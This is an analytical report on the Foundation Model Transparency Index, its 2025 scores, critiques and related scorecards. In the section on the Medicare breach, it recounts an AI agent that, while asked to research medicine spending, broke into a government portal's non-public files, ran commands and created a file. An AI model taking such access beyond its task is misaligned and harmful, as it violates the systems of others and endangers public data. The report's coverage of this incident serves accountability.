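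Wan and colleagues also write that scores have returned to their 2023 level. The six companies scored in all three editions averaged 36, 54 and 43, so their average is still above its 2023 level. But the team wrote all six companies' reports in 2023 and only Anthropic's in 2025, and that change alone would tend to raise the later scores. Anthropic, whose report the team wrote both times, rose from 36 to 46.

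Companies have become less willing to take part. Bommasani and colleagues report that 74% of the companies they contacted agreed to write a report in 2024, and 30% in 2025. Asking different companies again explains only part of this drop. In 2025 the team approached at least 11 companies that had written a report the year before, and four of them (Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI) did not write another. No company that had stayed out in 2024 took part in 2025.

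### A different list of questions

Even the comparison of the same nine companies has a serious weakness, because they answered different questions in the two years. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, only nine were unchanged, and the other 36 came from rewriting, splitting or merging old ones.

The team raised several standards in the new list but made other questions easier, for example by asking for only the five largest data sources. Nobody has published an estimate of how these changes affect the list's overall difficulty.

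The new questions were answerable. In 2025 some developer earned the point on at least 97 of the 100 indicators, compared with 96 in 2024. IBM alone earned 95. It missed a point on usage data, where Writer got full marks, and another on rules for users, where Anthropic did. IBM's rise of 31 points is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the standard was impossible to meet.

The best way to measure the effect of the redesign would be to score the 2024 reports again with the 2025 questions. An easier test is to compare only the nine unchanged indicators, which for nine companies gives 81 pairs of answers to the same question a year apart. Wan and colleagues examined these answers, but they give examples rather than a count of points gained and lost. That count would be better evidence of whether transparency fell than the difference between 58 and 41.

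### What companies stopped disclosing

The examples are good evidence about particular companies. Each row below compares what a developer disclosed on a subject in the two years:

| Developer | Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | Nothing |
| OpenAI | Provider of computing power | Microsoft Azure | Nothing |
| OpenAI | Enforcing its rules for users | Human reviewers, automated detection, warnings, suspensions and bans | The model can refuse some requests for images |
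| Meta | Training chips | 16,000 Nvidia A100s | The type of chip and 7.38 million hours of use, but not the number of chips |
| Meta | Behaviour the model should avoid | Three groups of risks, with examples | Nothing |
| Amazon | New versions of its models | Notice to customers and time to switch | No policy for its Nova models, only a label for each model's stage of life |

Most of these companies had moved to a newer flagship, so they had not necessarily deleted anything. For example, the details of how OpenAI enforced its rules came from the GPT-4 system card, but the team scored OpenAI on o3 in 2025. A customer who wants to know about the model they are using is still worse off. Meta had described its restrictions on Llama 2 in a technical report but released no such report for Llama 4.

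A lost point doesn't always mean that a company has become more secretive. Mistral lost the point for open weights because it had stopped releasing the weights of its flagship model, and it said so openly. A company can also give a less precise answer without its score changing. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported training on 768 Nvidia A100s and 2,048 of Google's chips. A year later, for a new model, it reported "about 1,500 processors" in a rough 60:40 split between Nvidia and Google, and received the same score.

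Wan and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate decline, so we can't infer from them how common it was. Some developers disclosed more. IBM gained points in all three domains, and 11 of Writer's 16 extra points were for downstream information. The index itself seems to have increased disclosure about how developers protect their models' weights from theft. Eight of the 13 developers now describe this, and Wan and colleagues report that some of them did so for the first time while taking part in the 2025 edition.

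## What does a point prove about a developer?

A point on the Foundation Model Transparency Index proves that a developer has published a statement meeting the written standard for one question. The statement may be false, and the practice it describes may be bad. Since the index team tightened several standards in 2025, the statement is more likely to be detailed enough to use.

### What one of IBM's points shows

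In 2025 IBM earned a point for testing its model's risks before release and publishing the results. IBM's answer, reproduced by Wan and colleagues, gives the model's scores for seven kinds of harm under a testing framework called ATTAQ. The scores range from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception, and higher is better.

A reader might take this point to mean that IBM published something about risk, that its figures are correct, that they are detailed enough to use, or that the model is safe. The rules support some of these claims much better than others.

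IBM published figures in useful detail. A hospital that wants to summarise patient records can see that, of the seven areas, the model is weakest on leaking personal information. The point does not show that the figures are correct, because scoring does not include rerunning a developer's tests. But IBM also published its prompts and some code, so outsiders can check the figures, and it was the only developer to earn a separate point for this.

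The point does not prove that a model is safe, because the indicator requires no minimum result. IBM would have earned the same point with scores of 0.2, so the hospital has to decide for itself whether 0.81 is good enough.

Other indicators work the same way. One covers how developers pay the people who produce their training data, where these people live and what protections they have. A company can earn this point only by disclosing that information, whether it pays well or badly.

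Readers can just as easily mistake a score of 0 for proof that a developer lacks a practice. Anthropic got no point for its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, because it had not published some of the key terms.

Bommasani and colleagues raised the bar for several indicators in 2025 so that disclosures would contain useful information. Exceptions remain, such as the points that Writer earned for explaining why it lacked usage statistics. The amount of evidence behind a point also varies a lot. The table below uses the counts that Wan and colleagues give for three subjects:

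| Number of the 13 developers that earned the point for | Capabilities | Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the kinds they worked on or considered | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Publishing test results | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Publishing code and prompts for repeating the tests | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Nine developers received the point for listing the risks they considered, but only one received the point for risk tests that others can repeat. The two points count equally toward the total score.

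### Who checks that the answers are true?

Wan and colleagues describe in detail how the team collected, scored and discussed the answers, but no step for checking whether an answer is true. Under its rule against using press reports, the team would exclude even a newspaper investigation that contradicted a company's answer. The companies carried out what Wan and colleagues call "final validation", the last check before publication.

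Anyone can see whether a developer has released its model's weights or published its terms of use. Readers can also easily confirm what a published policy says, though not necessarily whether the developer follows it. For most figures on data, computing power and money, they have only the company's word. Wan and colleagues note that outsiders find it very difficult to estimate what a model cost to build, so IBM's figure of $10 million is valuable but hard to check.

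In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, published in his AI newsletter the month the index launched, Lambert (2023) objected that the team compared open models directly with closed ones, even though outsiders can't verify most of what the developers of closed models claim. By contrast, anyone who has an open model's weights can count its parameters and run it on any test they like.

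This objection still holds, even though the team now has a clear standard for reproducible tests, which gives developers a reason to make their results checkable. Only two developers met that standard for capabilities, and on most other subjects a developer earns the same point whether or not anyone could verify its claim.

### A product or a research project?

Lambert's post introduced a longer critique he had written with SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, also published the critique and later a revised version. The four critics argued that the index really measures how well a company documents a commercial product. They were not neutral, because they had worked on BLOOMZ, one of the ten models in the first edition, or belonged to institutions that had.

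The critics mainly distinguish between a model and a service. A research group may put a model online once, under a licence, and have no further contact with the people who download it. A company such as OpenAI runs its models as a service, with accounts, rules and staff to enforce them. Questions about banning users and hearing their appeals make sense only for a service. The critics counted more than ten questions that could not apply to a model like BLOOMZ. For example, Hugging Face, the model-sharing company that the index team scored for BLOOMZ, could not have known what share of applications belonged to each market sector without secretly monitoring its users.

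The index team replied to one part of this complaint by telling the critics that it would award points to a developer for disclosing that it does not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to disclaim everything someone might accuse them of. They have a point about research projects, but an explicit statement from a company with millions of customers that it doesn't sell their data is worth having.

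The team has since moved much closer to the critics' position. EleutherAI had written that if the index was meant to evaluate services, it "should say so". Wan and colleagues now describe it as a measure of AI companies' transparency. They leave out academic and non-profit developers and have added questions about organisation charts, product plans and internal oversight.

This makes the comparison fairer, but readers of the 2025 scores can't see how the companies compare with research projects that have no product to protect and may well disclose the most.

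### The dispute over BLOOMZ

BLOOMZ is a language model from BigScience, an open research collaboration. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that they wanted to score Hugging Face as a company they could track over time, and acknowledge that Hugging Face did not build BLOOMZ alone. According to the critics, only four of the model's 19 authors came from Hugging Face. They also thought the index had scored the wrong model, since BigScience had built an earlier one, BLOOM, specifically to show how to develop AI transparently.

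The critics accused the team of overlooking information that was easy to find. The team gave BLOOMZ no point for disclosing who owned the computers used in training, but this was in the BLOOMZ paper, which the model's documentation linked to at the start. The critics found a similar mistake about the training data. They also argued that BLOOMZ had wrongly lost at least seven points on what users could and could not do, which the model's licence already stated.

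The critics then rescored BLOOMZ on the same 100 questions and gave it 85 (87 in the first version of their critique). Hugging Face's official score was the second highest in that edition, behind Meta's 54 and ahead of OpenAI's 48. A score of 85 would have put the company more than 30 points ahead of every other developer.

People who had worked on the model or with its makers are not ideal judges of it, so the score of 85 is not established. Bommasani and colleagues also let every developer contest its scores before publication, which gave developers a chance to point out a missed paper. All ten responded, and eight disputed some of their scores.

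The official score was still probably too low, because the team had searched for all the information itself. AI21 Labs gained 50 points in the second edition, when it answered the questions directly. The highest score in that edition, which used the same 100 questions, was 85, and it went to a developer of an open model. An open project that wrote its own answers could therefore reach the critics' figure.

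### What released weights and data are worth

Many researchers consider a project transparent if it releases its model, data and tests. The critics calculated that releasing weights and data earned a developer only three of the 100 points in 2023. They had first claimed, wrongly, that releasing weights earned no points, and later published a correction.

The index team replied that a developer with open weights could score on six indicators, including a change log and a policy for retiring old versions. The critics found that GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI has not released, had earned five of the six, so releasing the weights made a difference of one point.

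The 2025 list still gives few points for releasing materials. It gives one point each for releasing the model's weights, giving a third party access to the training data, describing the data well enough for others to replicate it, and releasing the training code. Reproducible tests can add three more. A developer that released everything a researcher needs to study and rebuild its model would therefore earn about seven points directly, and would have to earn the rest by answering questions.

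Whether seven points is too few depends on what the reader wants to know. A researcher can learn more from the weights and data than from dozens of written answers, but a law firm can't use the weights to find out what happens to its clients' contracts. The critics' more basic complaint was that the team never settled what transparency is for, and without an agreed purpose nobody can show that any number of points is right.

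The critics' objection about GPT-4 was stronger, and the team has since improved the index on this point. In 2023, GPT-4 got half of the points for methods and basic information, although the critics thought OpenAI had disclosed nothing of substance about how it built the model. Under the 2025 standards, OpenAI's o3 earned none of the four points for information about the model.

Several smaller complaints also preceded changes, and may have led to them. The critics argued that developers who rent computers often can't find out how much energy they used. Since 2025, such a developer can earn the point by naming the company that has the figure. The critics also objected to two questions about "trustworthiness" because nobody agreed on how to test it, and the team has since merged that topic into its questions on risk. The team kept a question about detecting model-generated text and images,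 although the critics said in 2023 that no reliable method existed for text.

They also complained that some groups of questions were really one question with several levels, which gives extra weight to a topic. The 2025 list still has such groups. For example, it has separate questions about which methods a developer uses to process its data, what each method is for and how the developer carries it out, so a single good paragraph could earn all three points.

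### Testing the equal weights

OpenAI scored 35 in 2025 and DeepSeek scored 32, so OpenAI ranks higher. But OpenAI earned at most three points on the upstream questions, which cover what goes into a model, and DeepSeek earned at least seven. Suppose that a reader considers these questions twice as important as the others:

| | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Published score, out of 100 | 35 | 32 |
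| Upstream points, out of 34 | at most 3 | at least 7 |
| Score with upstream points doubled, out of 134 | at most 38 | at least 39 |

DeepSeek now comes out ahead, although neither company has disclosed anything more or less.

OpenAI and DeepSeek disclose very different things. Wan and colleagues report that the two received the same mark on 53 of the 100 indicators, which, given their totals, means they have only ten points in common. Another 25 points went only to OpenAI and 22 only to DeepSeek. DeepSeek disclosed how long the final training run took and what hardware it used, while OpenAI earned no points on computing power. On monitoring after release and safeguards in products, OpenAI earned ten of the 12 points and DeepSeek earned none. Someone choosing between the companies should compare them on those subjects rather than on their totals, which differ by three points.

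Some rankings hardly depend on the weights. Anthropic earned every point that OpenAI did except two, plus 13 others, so it stays ahead unless those two count for more than the 13 combined. IBM missed only five points and would lead under any reasonable weighting. The weights matter most in the middle of the ranking, where the best-known companies are.

Equal weighting is defensible because any other weighting would give people one more thing to dispute. The team also publishes the score for each indicator, so readers who disagree can apply their own weights.

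### Can a company buy a good score?

The critics predicted that the index would become a "mostly pay-to-win game". They expected companies to hire people to write something about every item on the list without discussing any of it seriously, and established firms to win because they have the most staff. They cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming for it. They also warned of transparency-washing, in which a company uses disclosure to deflect scrutiny from what it does. Bommasani and colleagues had raised both dangers in the founding paper, but the critics accused them of ignoring those dangers when they built the index.

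In 2023, 82 of the 100 indicators were each met by at least one developer, but no developer scored above 54. Bommasani and colleagues called this gap "low-hanging fruit" and advised developers to learn from their competitors. The critics thought developers could use the same result as a guide to scoring 82 by imitating each other.

Imitation is a problem only for some questions. A company that copies its rival's habit of publishing energy use still has to publish its own figure, but it could copy the rival's rules for users almost word for word. Developers earn a far larger share of the available points on rules for users than on computing power. This fits the critics' view that paperwork is the easiest way to gain points, although companies need those rules anyway.

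The prediction about established firms has failed so far. Google, Amazon and Meta can afford to hire as many writers as they need, yet they scored far below Writer and AI21 Labs, both start-ups. Companies gained points after replying to their first marks, so effort does raise scores, but the richest companies have mostly chosen not to make that effort.

Vague reassurance doesn't always earn points. When the team asked AI21 Labs about the environmental effects of training, the company replied that its computing providers had active sustainability and carbon-offset programmes. It received no points for energy, carbon or water. The team also rewrote the list in 2025, which makes gaming harder because companies can't prepare years ahead for questions they haven't seen.

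The best evidence against the critics is the information that the index has led developers to disclose. In the 2024 edition, developers published new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Every developer also scored in 2023 disclosed something new. New information accounted for about half of the points that AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer each received. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computation they had used and on what hardware.

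*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) claims only that the index "likely contributes" to such improvements. That seems too modest for the facts in the reports themselves, because the companies supplied them in answer to the team's questions. But 16.6 is a count of indicators, and some of the new answers were easy to give. For instance, several companies disclosed that they did not use human labour to create data. The gains can also be temporary, as AI21 Labs showed when it stopped reporting its energy use.

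The public now knows more about how developers say they protect their models' weights from theft, but not whether those protections would work. Jennifer Wang and colleagues, who include two leaders of the index, studied 16 companies that had made safety commitments to the Biden White House. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 had published nothing on their commitment to secure model weights. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 developers earned the point for describing this security, some with new disclosures. The two groups of companies differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Even Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, earned the point.

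Transparency-washing is harder to assess. The critics gave no example of a developer using its score to avoid scrutiny, but they were writing in the month the index came out, when there had been little time for one to emerge. The danger remains as long as people treat a high score as proof of good conduct. IBM, for example, already promotes its models by emphasizing trust and governance. A score of 95 would suit that advertising, even though none of the 95 points depends on how safe its models are.

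### The scorers' own interests

The people who decide what counts as a good answer have some ties to the companies they score. Wan and colleagues declare these at length:

| Person or body | Declared interest |
|---|---|
| Kevin Klyman | Joined Google in October 2025 |
| Shayne Longpre | Intern at Google in 2022 and 2024 |
| Sayash Kapoor | Worked at Meta until December 2020 |
| Percy Liang | Researcher at Google in 2011–12; consultant to Microsoft until May 2023; co-founder of Together AI, an AI company that the index does not score |
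| Rishi Bommasani | One of the 13 authors of the EU code of practice |
| The two Stanford centres that house the index | Partnerships with companies including Google and IBM |

Klyman's move to Google looks the most awkward because he helped lead the project, but the team says it had finalised all the scores before he started there. Google's score fell from 47 to 41, which is no sign of favouritism.

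IBM is a partner of the Stanford centres and has the highest score in the index's history. Wan and colleagues say that the centres' partnerships did not affect the scoring. Readers can check this, because IBM's answers and the reasons for each mark are public. IBM also leads Writer by 23 points, which is too large a gap to be explained by a few generous marks.

Bommasani's interest is different. He helped write the code of practice and then helped compare companies that signed it with companies that didn't. The signatories scored higher, which could have been used to promote the code, but he and his co-authors didn't credit the code for the difference. His views may have had more effect on the choice of questions, where bias would be harder to spot than in a single score.

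The team let at least one of its critics, Lambert, review the 2025 indicators. Wan and colleagues thank him but don't record what he thought of the indicators.

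## What lies outside the index, and why do developers withhold information?

The 2025 index scores 13 companies on 100 questions, using one model from each. It includes nothing about Microsoft's models and little about how any company uses a model before releasing it. Developers also leave many questions unanswered, and some of their reasons are better than others.

### Companies without a score

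Wan and colleagues write that ten of the 23 companies they approached did not take part and received no score, but the paper names only nine. Zhipu AI and Stability AI never replied, while 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. One company argued that this type of transparency is not appropriate for businesses that sell to other businesses. That is hard to accept, because the three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

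Microsoft avoided a score by refusing to participate, but Anthropic refused and was scored anyway. A company that expects a low score therefore does better to refuse, unless the index team considers it too important to leave out. Three of the nine missing companies (Baidu, Zhipu AI and 01.AI) are Chinese, so Alibaba and DeepSeek are the only Chinese companies in the index.

### One model from each, as of May 2025

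Twelve of the 13 flagship models in the index produce only text. The other, Midjourney V7, makes images, and none makes video or sound. The index is therefore little help to photographers or singers who worry about their work being copied, especially as Midjourney earned no points for disclosing what went into its model. The index also scores only each developer's flagship, and developers may treat their other models quite differently. Several release some models openly and keep others closed.

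The index scores the flagship models of May 2025. By November 2026 OpenAI had moved from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, so a customer choosing a model that month would have found a score for the older model. A company's terms of use or whistleblower policy will probably still apply to later models, but its figures for energy and training data apply only to the model they describe. A company may also disclose fewer figures for its next model, as AI21 Labs did.

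### Subjects the questions miss

None of the 100 questions covers what a company does with a model internally before release, which models it gave up on, or what it tells governments in private. These are the nearest ones:

| Subject | Nearest questions in the index | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Use inside the company before release | The stages of a model's release; whether anyone reviews the model before deployment | What staff use the model for, for how long, under what safeguards, and what goes wrong |
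| Abandoned models | Computing power, including experiments; the procedure for retiring old versions | Which models the company dropped, and why |
| Information for governments only | Whether the developer coordinates tests with government bodies; its commitments to governments; its five largest government contracts | What it told a government, and when |

Developers can answer these questions without describing a particular model. Google, for example, says that it may test a model internally, then give it to trusted outsiders, then to a small share of its users. It doesn't say how long its staff used Gemini 2.5 before the public could, or what they let it do.

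Abandoned work appears only as part of a total. IBM reported spending $2 million on hyperparameter searches, which are trial runs to find good settings for training, and Writer spent about $1.5 million on research and development. Neither figure shows what failed. If a company trained a model, found it dangerous and shelved it, the company could answer every question without mentioning the model.

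Companies sometimes have good reason to share information privately instead of publishing it. Publishing a new way around a safeguard, for example, would help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that its industry members exchange: flaws in models or their safeguards, threats from people who try to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. But outsiders can't easily check whether companies use this arrangement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of a separate scorecard of AI companies, says it is unclear how the arrangement is implemented and used.

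The index also leaves out some of a model's effects. The questions on energy, carbon and water cover only the final training run, so a developer can get full marks without publishing anything about the energy used to answer its users. The team asks for an assessment of a model's benefits, but its only questions about harm after release cover security incidents and misuse. No indicator covers effects on mental health, although Wan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI discloses significantly more about its models' effects in this area than Anthropic does.

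*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), a November audit for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes five measures of whether people can inspect a model's written reasoning. It found that no leading developer reports all five, though each has been reported by at least one.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. The dates below are Australian, where it was already 19 June:

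| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
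| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, so it probably didn't know about it for most of the first 54 days. It then took another 29 days to tell Australia. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*, the company attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Albanese also objected that OpenAI had written to a public mailbox for security tips instead of contacting the government directly. A year earlier, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that it aimed to "respond to incidents in a rapid, coordinated way".

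The index includes the question "Are major security incidents involving the model disclosed?" The 2025 scores predate the breach, so they don't show how OpenAI would answer this question today.

The question may not apply. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so it may not have used the flagship model. The incident may not count as "major" either, because Services Australia rated its impact as low. Albanese announced the breach, and the index team relies on what companies publish themselves, so OpenAI's comments to journalists might not be enough.

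Even if OpenAI published its own account and earned the point, the score wouldn't show how long it had waited, since a company that announced a breach the next day would also get a 1. News reports in September said OpenAI gives itself six business days to make an incident public if it is ready for disclosure, and 12 if it needs a minor investigation. OpenAI took about 20 business days just to email Services Australia, though the limits may not have applied then. The index team could ask companies for their time limits and for the dates they discovered each incident, told the victim and told the public. Readers could then check whether a company had met its own limits.

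A yes-or-no answer also can't show how complete an account is. In its email, OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had run instructions on the server, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. In a public statement to Information Age, reported in *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the company said the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. In both, it reported no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. But someone who read only the public statement would not know that the agent had created a file on a government server.

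The government's first account was incomplete too. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agent's contact with three other official websites as "entirely normal". According to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public medical data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare.

Scorers also cannot count incidents that nobody has revealed. A company that has published no incidents may have had none, may be hiding them, or may have missed them, as OpenAI did for weeks.

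Who receives a disclosure also matters. For two weeks in September, the government knew about the breach but the public didn't. An index of public disclosure would have given OpenAI a 0 during that time, the same score as for a cover-up, because OpenAI's email was private. But an immediate announcement could have done harm, because the vulnerable portal stayed online until 15 September. The head of information security at Services Australia also wanted OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

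### The reasons developers give

Developers often withhold information without giving a specific reason. OpenAI answered the question about public datasets with "Not disclosed". For Anthropic, whose report the index team prepared, Wan and colleagues report the same sentence for 27 indicators. It calls the information proprietary and cites the need "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Because the wording never changes, readers can't judge whether secrecy is more justified for some indicators than for others.

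Google was more forthcoming and gave reasons for withholding information on particular subjects. The table below lists these reasons next to some developers that published that kind of information anyway.

| Google's reason | Subject | Developers that disclosed more |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of data poisoning | Training data and how Google acquired it | IBM earned all 17 points on acquiring data and its properties; AI21 Labs earned 11 of 12 on acquiring it |
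| Trade secrets and reverse engineering | Computing power and the model's architecture | IBM and Writer earned all nine points on computing power |
| No standard methods | Environmental effects | IBM and Writer gave energy, carbon and water; Meta gave carbon |
| Confidential business information | Total cost of the model | IBM and Writer |
| Difficulty of measurement | Main distribution channels and effects of use | IBM and Writer earned six of seven points on impact |

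Data poisoning means planting harmful material where a developer will collect it for training. An attacker could use a list of a developer's sources, at least if the developer plans to collect from them again. But this risk is a poor reason to withhold the mix of languages in the data, which Google also didn't disclose.

Google warns that a competitor could work out much of its approach by combining the amount of computation, the number of parameters (the learned numbers in a model), the architecture and a summary of the training data. It also fears that reverse engineering could expose security weaknesses. The trade-secret argument is a reasonable one against publishing everything, but a weaker one against publishing any single item. Google could, for example, disclose the amount of computation and keep the architecture secret. But it earned one of the nine points on computing power and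 none of the four for information about the model.

Different methods can produce very different results, as Meta's two figures for Llama 4's carbon emissions show, so a single number without its method would be almost useless for comparing companies. But Meta published both figures and explained the difference, and any other developer could do the same. Differences in method also don't justify withholding figures for computing power, because Google endorses the Frontier Model Forum's method for calculating it and still withholds the result.

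IBM's and Writer's disclosures give some support to Google's worry about disclosing costs. Wan and colleagues calculate that IBM spent 40% of its money on data, 40% on research and development and 20% on the final training run, while Writer spent nothing on data, 20% on research and development and 80% on the final run. These figures might interest customers, but they would also interest competitors planning their own budgets. Google could limit the damage by publishing a total without a breakdown.

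Google doesn't list copyright, though it may be one of the industry's strongest motives for withholding information. Wan and colleagues infer that ongoing lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data. A company is unlikely to give that reason publicly, because it would suggest that the company may have infringed copyright. Wan and colleagues also suggest that publishing a model's risks could invite lawsuits from customers harmed by them, whereas publishing its capabilities helps to sell it. Wanting to avoid lawsuits is understandable, but for the public it's a poor argument for secrecy, because a photographer with a valid claim, for example, needs the same information that would hurt the company.

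Google concludes that the risk of publishing its computing figures outweighs the benefit. That judgement might be right, but it isn't neutral, because Google would bear most of the risk while researchers, customers and the public would get most of the benefit.

### Is it fair to compare Google with IBM?

IBM and Writer published much of what Google withheld, but they had less to lose. Their models cost about $10 million or less, and IBM's has only 8 billion parameters. A competitor trying to build the most capable model would learn little from IBM's figures. IBM may also gain from disclosure, because it sells to businesses and contrasts its models with others "trained on pirated data". IBM's example shows that a company can collect and publish this information, but it doesn't show that Google could do so with as little harm to its business.

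DeepSeek is a better comparison because it is a leading Chinese developer and its flagship, R1, is much larger than IBM's. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each earned three of the four points for information about the model, but all three release their models' weights, so they can't keep much of the architecture secret anyway. DeepSeek also disclosed the length and hardware of R1's final training run and who provided the computers. It even published how it divided computing power among its teams, which nobody could have learned from R1's weights.

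Smaller companies can also be secretive. Mistral and Midjourney, both start-ups, earned no points on the upstream questions. AI21 Labs scored very well for disclosing how it acquired its data but earned no points for disclosing the data's properties.

Wan and colleagues see such differences as evidence that disclosure is largely a company's choice. They write that even without IBM, Midjourney and Mistral, one company scores 0% and another 90% on every large group of upstream questions. Their scores support this claim for acquiring data and for computing power, but not for the properties of the data, where the highest score without IBM is Writer's 40%. For those properties, only IBM's score shows that a company can disclose everything the team asks for.

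Developers could make some disclosures less risky by delaying them. The index team accepted computing and energy figures for an earlier version of IBM's flagship model, so it might accept older figures from other developers. Google's competitors would gain much less from the computing total for a model that Google had replaced. Delay would reduce the risk of disclosing training data less, since a copyright claim can outlast the model.

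Some of the missing information would never help competitors build better models. For example, Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Google, Amazon, Meta, Alibaba, xAI and others don't explain whether data that users ask to have deleted is also removed from the training data.

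## How do other scorecards rank the same developers?

An AI developer's rank depends heavily on the scorecard. xAI shares last place on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, yet it is among the leaders when language models score companies' public documents. IBM leads the index but came seventh of 16 in a study of promises to the White House. Most of these gaps arise because the researchers asked different questions, and others because they scored different models or because the scoring itself is doubtful.

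Four other scorecards cover many of the same developers:

| Subject | Evidence | Scorers | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics covered in public documents | Web searches in 2025 | Three language models, by majority vote | 0–100%, with weights |
| Promises to the White House | Companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 | Two researchers, whose whole team settled disagreements | 30 yes-or-no indicators, as a percentage |
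| Safety practice | Public documents, press reports, test results and a survey, up to 3 June 2026 | Seven outside experts | A+ to F |
| Openness of models | Released files and documents, up to August 2026 | A small team of academics and volunteers | 15 features, each a matter of degree |

### Public documents scored by language models

Developers describe their models in documents that follow no common format. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found 947 different section titles in the documents of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. Information about use alone appeared under 97 names. They therefore built a program that finds a model's documents and scores them under eight headings:

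| Heading | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25% | Jailbreaks, hallucinations, deception |
| Critical risk | 20% | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, child safety |
| Model details | 15% | Version, architecture |
| Model data | 15% | Training dataset and how the developer processed it |
| Intended use | 10% | Intended users, uses to avoid |
| Inputs and outputs | 6% | Types of input, token count |
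| Implementation and sustainability | 5% | Hardware, energy |
| Risk mitigations | 4% | Safeguards |

The published table lists 36 items under the headings, though the text gives the number as 23. For each item, the program runs a web search and passes the results to three language models. Each of the three labels the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the program uses the majority label. It then adds up the weighted scores. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3, so anyone could afford to repeat it with every new release.

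The weights favour safety, which is a defensible choice. With these weights, however, a company could score 80% without publishing anything about its training data, hardware or energy use.

xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta each reached 80%, while smaller providers ranged from 40% to 65%. The item on deceptive behaviour lost the most points, 148 across all the models. At four points a model, that is about three quarters of the 200 available. Items with a high weight can lose more points than others, however, so the list of biggest gaps partly reflects the weights.

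The results for Google's Gemini 2.5 suggest that the scoring is generous. The project's public dashboard, also called the AI Transparency Atlas, shows 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on model details, which include the architecture, but the Stanford team gave Google none of the four points for basic information about Gemini 2.5. The dashboard also shows 100% for implementation and sustainability, which include energy use, although Google had given the Stanford team no figures for energy use, carbon emissions or water use in training. Google may have published more between the two scorings, or the language models may have given credit for figures on something other than training. On architecture, though, the simplest explanation is that the models gave credit for a vaguer answer.

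Majority voting removes only some errors, because all three language models read the same search results. If their mistakes were independent and each model mislabelled one item in ten, at least two of the three would be wrong on just 2.8% of items (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). But if the search misses a table deep in a long PDF, all three will mark the item absent. If it returns a passage that sounds specific but doesn't answer the question, all three may accept it. Wan and colleagues had the same trouble with their AI agent, and they checked every passage by hand. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human scorers, and they don't explain what happens when the three models pick three different labels.

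### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) splits the eight into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the promise to protect unreleased model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

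The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, IBM scored 53%, and Apple came last with 13%.

Companies scored lowest on their commitment to secure model weights, averaging 17%. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but only 17% fits its company scores. Eleven companies scored zero, and only Anthropic showed evidence of an insider-threat programme. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. This is odd because a company that offers rewards has good reason to advertise them.

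Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that each company had kept its promises, but only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a score of 0 doesn't show that a company broke its promise. Security is also the subject on which companies can most easily justify disclosing nothing.

Some of the points are weak evidence too. All 16 companies earned the point for joining an information-sharing forum because they all belonged to the same government consortium. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The average watermarking score was 92%, partly because companies that don't generate images or sound automatically got full marks. Companies that largely don't develop models didn't automatically get full marks for securing model weights,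 which seems inconsistent.

The wording of the commitments caused much of the difficulty in scoring them. It is hard to say what would count as "advancing privacy", for instance. The two scorers agreed on 75.6% of their 480 decisions, compared with 89.4% agreement for the 2025 transparency index.

### Safety practice graded by experts

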